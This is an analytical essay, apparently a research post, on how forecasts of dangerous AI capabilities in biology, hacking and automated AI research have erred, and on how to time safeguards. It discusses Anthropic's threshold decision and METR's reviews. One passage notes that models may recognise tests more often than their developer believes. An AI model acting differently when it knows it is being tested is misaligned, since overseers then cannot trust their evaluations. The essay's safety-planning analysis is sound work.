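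Studies of computer-based work have found larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, although the models alone often scored higher than the beginners using them. The study had only 57 participants, and some had experience evaluating models or writing prompts.

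Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes another positive result, from the UK's AI Security Institute. With AI, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as they were with only the internet. The institute checked this in a laboratory, which is stronger evidence than a written test, but writing a workable plan is still easier than carrying it out.

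Newer models have not yet had a comparable public trial. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the AI company Reflection gave beginners five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus, using either its Beam model or a rival model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helped them. The evidence for this is weak because the sample was small, one participant's result was very different from the rest, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Comparing two models also can't show how much either adds to an internet search. Reflection is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

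### OpenAI's risk ratings

AI companies also rate how dangerous their own models are, and forecasters can predict those ratings. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise each of its four risk ratings by the end of 2025. The outcomes below come from Epoch AI.

| Risk area | Change in rating | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
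| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI removed the category | None |

The median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26 on the three resolved questions, no better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. This is because of the biological and chemical rating, without which the average would be 0.14. That rating's resolution is also the most doubtful of the three, because OpenAI changed its framework during the year.

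Under the original framework, a model could reach "high" by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by helping someone with basic training create a known one. Many respondents argued that the first would be hard, and Epoch AI agrees. They also didn't expect models to give non-experts that much help, but Epoch AI thinks this was wrong because GPT-5.2 seems to have met the second condition.

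Some respondents may have given low probabilities because they expected OpenAI to play down the risk. Epoch AI doubts that this was the main reason, since the same expectation would have lowered the forecasts for the other ratings too.

OpenAI's decision to raise the rating doesn't measure what people can do with its models, because a company might raise a rating as a precaution, before it has firm evidence, or delay raising it for commercial reasons. The higher rating is also compatible with the Active Site trial, which ended before GPT-5.2 came out. Epoch AI says the missed forecast fits an earlier study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI would help people. If Epoch means the virology survey, the comparison is too strong, because those forecasters underestimated a test score.

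### Hacking ability and the earlier trend

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It considered the model so good at hacking that it first gave access to selected organisations to help them secure their software. Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compared the model with the earlier trend.

Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index. Most of them test whether a model can write exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program. Epoch then compared Mythos Preview's score with the linear trend in models' scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5 months.

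Extending that line would have given a date of about November 2026 for a model this good at writing exploits, with a full range of July 2026 to May 2027. This measures the error of a trend line, not of a person's forecast.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why some people mistakenly thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Some early comparisons used an older version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, and several benchmarks were close to saturation.

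It is less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws reported in May was 262% above the 2025 level. However, Anthropic had provided up to $100 million of access to its models for this work, so the organisations may have found more flaws because they were searching harder. Earlier models might also have found many of the same flaws.

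Results from curl, a widely used program, support this explanation. Its maintainers had already scanned it with other AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. But curl has been checked so thoroughly that it may have few flaws left for any model to find. Epoch AI thinks the model's clearest advantages were fewer false alarms overall and better judgment of which flaws were serious.

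In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin points out that no good benchmark measures how well models find serious unknown flaws in important software. He was evenly split on whether people had overstated Mythos' abilities, and noted that steady progress can still lead to a sudden change in practice. For example, if breaking into most company networks takes a certain level of skill, steadily improving models will pass that level at some point, and the number of possible attacks could then rise very quickly.

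The trend has probably become steeper. In August, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also far above the earlier line, which makes it less likely that Mythos Preview was a one-off. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the UK government estimates that AI's cyber capabilities now double every four months, compared with every eight months before. A forecaster who relied on the older rate would predict a 2.8-fold increase over a year instead of an eightfold one.

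### Too slow on tests, too fast in practice?

In biology, forecasters expected models to improve on the test more slowly than they did, but overestimated how much models would help in practice. Forecasts of scores on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, were also too low, and Mythos Preview was ahead of its trend.

One explanation is that forecasters overestimate how closely test scores track practical ability. By the time of the laboratory trial, o3 had already outscored 94% of the virologists who took the virology test, according to METR. Forecasters who knew this could reasonably have expected such a model to help beginners a lot. They may have overcorrected for an earlier mistake.

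The evidence for the pattern is very thin. The virology survey provides one clear forecasting miss on a test, and probably a second. The evidence on practical work comes from a single laboratory trial in which nine people completed the core tasks. AI also helped less than experts had forecast in METR's 2025 trial with programmers. But if forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, the results of two trials would both fall below their forecasts a quarter of the time. Both trials took place in 2025, so they may only show what models of that period lacked.

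OpenAI's biological and chemical rating concerns practical help, and forecasters thought an increase was unlikely. If the rating reflects what GPT-5.2 can do for non-experts, forecasters also underestimated how quickly practical help would improve.

Repeating the laboratory trial would be the best check, and Parry and colleagues already have forecasts for a repeat. After seeing the 2025 result, their median forecaster expected 7% of people with language models to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 were between 6% and 7.5%. In a group of 77, only exactly five successes would fall in that range. That would happen less than a fifth of the time even if the true rate were 7%, so a small miss would be little evidence that the forecasts were wrong.

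A large increase in the success rate would be much more informative. If 25% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without them, forecasters would have expected the models to provide practical help much later than they did. Forecasters told Parry and colleagues that such a result would raise their median estimate of outbreak risk in 2028 to 0.7%.

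## Planning with forecasts that err

Anyone who decides when a safeguard has to be ready needs a plan that allows for forecasting errors as large as past ones.

### From a forecast to a start date

1. **Name the capability and the test that will show it.** Nobody can act on a phrase such as "dangerous in biology". A result such as "three in ten beginners complete the core laboratory tasks with the model's help" is specific enough, although that test takes months to run.
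2. **Collect forecasts from several groups.** These should include specialists, superforecasters and, if possible, staff who have seen unreleased results. No group has been reliably best, so it makes sense to keep their answers separate and look at how far apart they are.
3. **Add a trend extrapolation.** Log-odds suit benchmark scores, and doublings suit time horizons. *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, puts growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. An ability that needs a horizon eight times as long as today's is 11 months away at the faster rate and 23 months away at the slower one. The post expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, which is a reason to calculate both. Epoch AI also prepares its data in four different ways before fitting a trend, partly because more frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is.
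4. **Widen the range by past errors.** The pace multipliers for the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey ran from 0.5 to 1.9, with a standard deviation of a factor of about 1.6. Those forecasts covered one year. LEAP's errors on FrontierMath grew with the time span, so a two-year forecast needs a wider range.
5. **Plan for an early percentile of that range, not the median.** The safeguard should be ready by that date, and work should start early enough to make this possible.
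6. **Measure often, and recalculate the start date each time.**

The following numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose a safeguard takes nine months to build and the median forecast puts the capability 24 months away. If progress runs at k times the forecast pace and work starts today, the time to spare in months is

24 ÷ k − 9

| Pace compared with forecast | Capability arrives | Time to spare |
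|---|---|---|
| Half as fast | Month 48 | 39 months |
| As forecast | Month 24 | 15 months |
| Twice as fast | Month 12 | 3 months |
| Three times as fast | Month 8 | None: a month late |

The plan fails if progress is more than about 2.7 times as fast as forecast. Errors that large have happened, as when MATH scores rose about 3.9 times as much as forecast in the year to June 2022.

A constant multiplier may also be too simple if AI is speeding up AI research. If progress starts at twice the forecast pace and that pace doubles over a year, the capability arrives after about nine months instead of 12, which leaves almost no spare time.

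The nine months is also a forecast. If the work takes 30% longer than planned, the three spare months at double pace shrink to about nine days. Projects can also finish early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal, set on 19 February 2026, to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) by 1 January 2027. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders the company rewards for finding them. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed and finished on 6 October, after seven and a half months instead of ten and a half.

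### How early to plan for

The right percentile depends on what it costs to be early or late. Let E be the cost of having the safeguard ready one month too early, and L the cost of one month without it once the capability exists. Moving the planned date slightly earlier costs more if the capability arrives after that date and saves money or harm if it arrives before. These effects balance when

P × L = (1 − P) × E, so P = E ÷ (E + L)

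where P is the chance that the capability arrives before the safeguard. The rule comes from the same mathematics as the quantile score, with real costs in place of the penalties.

Suppose also that the uncertainty about the arrival date follows a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of two.

| Cost of a month late ÷ cost of a month early | Percentile to plan for | Ready by | Start by |
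|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | Month 24 | Month 15 |
| 3 | 25th | Month 15 | Month 6 |
| 9 | 10th | Month 10 | Month 1 |
| 19 | 5th | Month 8 | A month ago |

Planning for the median makes sense only if being late is no worse than being early. For a safeguard against weapons that could kill thousands of people, being late seems more than nine times as bad as being early, so work should start almost immediately. Even then, there is an 8% chance that the capability arrives before the safeguard is ready.

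This calculation assumes that harm builds up month by month. Some harm happens all at once, for example if a company publishes a dangerous model's weights and can't recall them. In that case the safeguard should be ready before the monthly chance of the capability arriving exceeds E divided by the size of the one-off harm. If that harm is 50 times as bad as being a month early, the limit is 2% a month. In the illustration, the monthly chance passes 2% during the eighth month, so here too the work should already have begun.

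A company and the public may prefer different dates for starting work on a safeguard, because the company pays for most of the early work while other people suffer most of the harm if the safeguard is late. A company that considers only its own interests will therefore start too late.

### Observed and expected thresholds

AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds at which the company promises or plans to take further safety measures. An observed threshold depends on a measured result, such as a test score. An expected threshold also depends on results the company thinks its models will reach.

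A threshold based on measured capability needs a margin, because models keep improving between tests and while the company builds the safeguard. If the company tests every three months and the safeguard takes nine months to build, the trigger has to be up to 12 months of progress below the dangerous level. That means acting at a third of the dangerous level if time horizons grow threefold a year, or at a tenth if they grow tenfold. The company therefore needs a forecast of growth to choose the margin, even though the threshold depends only on measurements.

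Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, since September 2023. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet its threshold for automated AI research. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving twice as fast as before, under these conditions:

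- The comparison is with both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help.
- Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

The policy distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why the difference is large. Progress comes from more training compute and better methods. If each contributes half and compute keeps growing at the same rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Researchers also need compute for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experimental compute matter equally, tripling the pace of discovery takes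 nine times as much labour.

Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates the initial labour speed-up at four to nine times, and perhaps ten by now because easy discoveries run out sooner. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve times. These figures depend heavily on the assumed model, but they show why a survey in which researchers say they work twice as fast would not meet the threshold.

The wording of a threshold can also change. Anthropic brought three new versions of its policy into effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on its updated threshold for automated research. A forecast of when a company will reach a threshold should therefore specify the policy version.

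### Anthropic's decision of November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress. It did so in an amendment to its prospectus, the document it must file before selling shares to the public. Zinner reports that Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

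A day earlier, Anthropic had said that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, although it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model, not the direction of the company's research.

On 26 October, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it might not identify a large acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it revised the prospectus to add that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. That experience was a reason not to wait for observed results, since a benchmark trend can show faster progress only after researchers have done the work behind it.

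The August report had sounded less urgent. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible.

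METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not.

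The public wording was accurate if the figure was 1.97, but it would have been just as accurate for a figure of 1.2. Someone planning a safeguard would act very differently in those two cases. Publishing the central estimate and a range would have avoided the problem.

It is also unclear why Anthropic didn't declare the threshold met on expectation in August, when the figures showed an acceleration that was nearly two and still growing, and so would soon pass two. Anthropic may have held back because it was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up. But it also believed that AI was a key factor in the faster trends continuing. The public evidence for meeting the threshold on expectation therefore looks almost as strong in August as in November, though Anthropic's private forecasts might have been evidence against it.

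METR published a broader study on 5 November, after working inside Anthropic for 11 weeks. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In the main measurement, the growth rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the result varied from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks were analysed, and was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

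Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The published range of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to confirm or rule this out, because it extends well below and well above two. If the relative error stayed the same, a company that waited until the bottom of the range passed two would act at a central estimate of about 2.5, while one that acted as soon as the top passed two would act at about 1.4. Choosing between these rules, like choosing a percentile, means weighing the risk of a late response against the risk of a false alarm.

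The expected threshold let Anthropic act without resolving this, but it also made the decision harder to check. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when, so nobody outside the company can score the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and Zinner notes that the redacted evidence included forecasts for future models.

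The policy's plans for this threshold include recording critical AI development work and using AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. They also include the improved jailbreak testing, which Anthropic had finished, at least for its biological weapons filters, five weeks before the announcement. If Anthropic had finished only by its January target, the testing would have been about seven weeks late.

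### Forecast, measure or prepare anyway

People who accept that forecasts err can still disagree about how to plan. They can rely on forecasts with a wide range, test models often and respond to the results, or build safeguards in advance regardless of the forecasts.

Forecasts give the most time to prepare, but they produce many false alarms. A planner who uses the 10th percentile in the illustration expects to be early nine times out of ten. Half the time, the safeguard will be ready at least 14 months before anyone needs it. Meanwhile, staff can't work on other safeguards, filters may block legitimate research, and people may take the next warning less seriously.

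Even a wide range doesn't help if forecasters misjudge what current models can already do, as the experts did in their forecasts for the virology test. Testing the current models first would have helped more than asking more experts.

Frequent testing would correct that mistake, but it can't make up for a safeguard that takes a long time to build. Suppose the planner in the illustration waits to build and tests every three months. At twice the forecast pace, the test in month 3 shows six months' worth of progress. The remaining 18 months' worth will take nine months, just long enough to build the safeguard. At three times the pace, the capability arrives in month 8, and a safeguard begun in month 3 is four months late. With more frequent tests the safeguard would be less late, but still by at least one month, because it takes nine months to build.

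Tests can also stop measuring progress when models saturate them. This had happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research by August 2026, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's own report acknowledges two more problems in its assessment of misaligned models: relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale, and models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

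Replacing tests with staff opinions isn't a simple solution. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a small survey with coarse answer options, and for counting a missing answer as a "no". METR recommended reporting more leading indicators, and accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low only because of other evidence that had appeared since.

High test scores may also overstate practical harm, as the 2025 laboratory trial suggested. A company that responds to every high score will pay for some safeguards it doesn't need, but waiting months for a practical trial delays the response further.

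Preparing in advance avoids much of this dependence on forecasts and tests. It works best for measures that protect against many threats, such as securing model weights and monitoring AI agents. The main objection is that nobody can prepare for everything, and a safeguard designed for today's models may not work on models two years from now. Finished safeguards also need checking. The same blog post reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its filters for chemical and biological risks.

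Competition makes preparation harder. Anthropic's policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but the company says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Governments could instead slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. The laws would also limit the speed of AI development, partly to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself without people). He opposes a complete pause. In the illustration, a safeguard begun today would be finished on time if a limit kept progress below 2.7 times the forecast pace. But regulators would have to measure the pace to enforce this, and METR had trouble distinguishing 1.5 times from 2.8 times even with access to internal data.

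The evidence suggests that companies should build cheap, widely useful safeguards now, use forecasts to decide when to start expensive ones, and use tests to decide when to switch on measures that restrict users.

Splitting a project into stages also reduces the cost of false alarms. Suppose the first four of the nine months are inexpensive design work, which the company does immediately. If progress is twice as fast as forecast, the company can then wait until month 7 instead of month 3 to commit to the expensive part, which gives it four more months of evidence. Splitting the project doesn't help if progress is three times as fast, because the whole project still takes nine months.

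The latest evidence makes waiting look riskier. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that naively extrapolating METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, while accepting that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. METR found no obvious bottleneck, but much of its evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. The extrapolation is therefore a poor median forecast but plausible enough to include in the early part of the range.

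### What developers could disclose

The most useful disclosure would be dated probability forecasts, published before each large training run. For example, a developer might write: "If we train this model with the planned compute, we expect its 80% time horizon to be 12 hours, with an 80% chance that it falls between 7 and 25 hours. There is a 15% chance that the model will meet our threshold for biological weapons." The record should also include the policy version, the test conditions and the names of the people who will judge the result.

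Companies have reasons to keep such forecasts private. Anthropic said it made its redactions in METR's study to remove information that could accelerate other developers. A company could still publish a cryptographic hash of a forecast, a short code calculated from the text, to prove when it made the forecast. If it later released the forecast, anyone could recalculate the code and check that the text had not changed. Publishing a hash would have let outsiders verify when OpenAI made its GPT-4 predictions.

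A hash doesn't stop a company from making biased forecasts. If a high forecast triggers expensive safeguards, staff have a reason to forecast low, and a prize for accuracy is unlikely to outweigh that. Embedded evaluators could make their own forecasts from the same data before seeing the company's. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators this kind of access.

Developers could also publish several facts that would improve outsiders' forecasts without revealing how a model works:

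- **The date on which most employees got access to a model.** METR used this date to put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones, according to Brinsa. It would show outsiders how far behind their information is.
- **How the company uses its compute.** This is one of three measurements in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The others are how much AI research AI itself performs and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic has published a first snapshot of all three. They describe the present, so forecasters would still have to estimate how fast the numbers will change.
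- **Past forecasts and goals, including failures.** Anthropic's archive of former safety goals keeps the original wording, target date and level of confidence. Replacing "moderate confidence" with a percentage would make the goals possible to score.

Errors on AI questions are correlated, so it would take years of scoring to learn which developers forecast well. Outsiders could still use the forecasts as evidence from the start.

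Deciding how long to keep forecasts sealed is harder. Six months of secrecy might protect a company's commercial lead, but it would take up two-thirds of the time needed to build the safeguard in the illustration. Companies should therefore send forecasts of dangerous capabilities to outside evaluators and the responsible government agency immediately, even if they delay publication.
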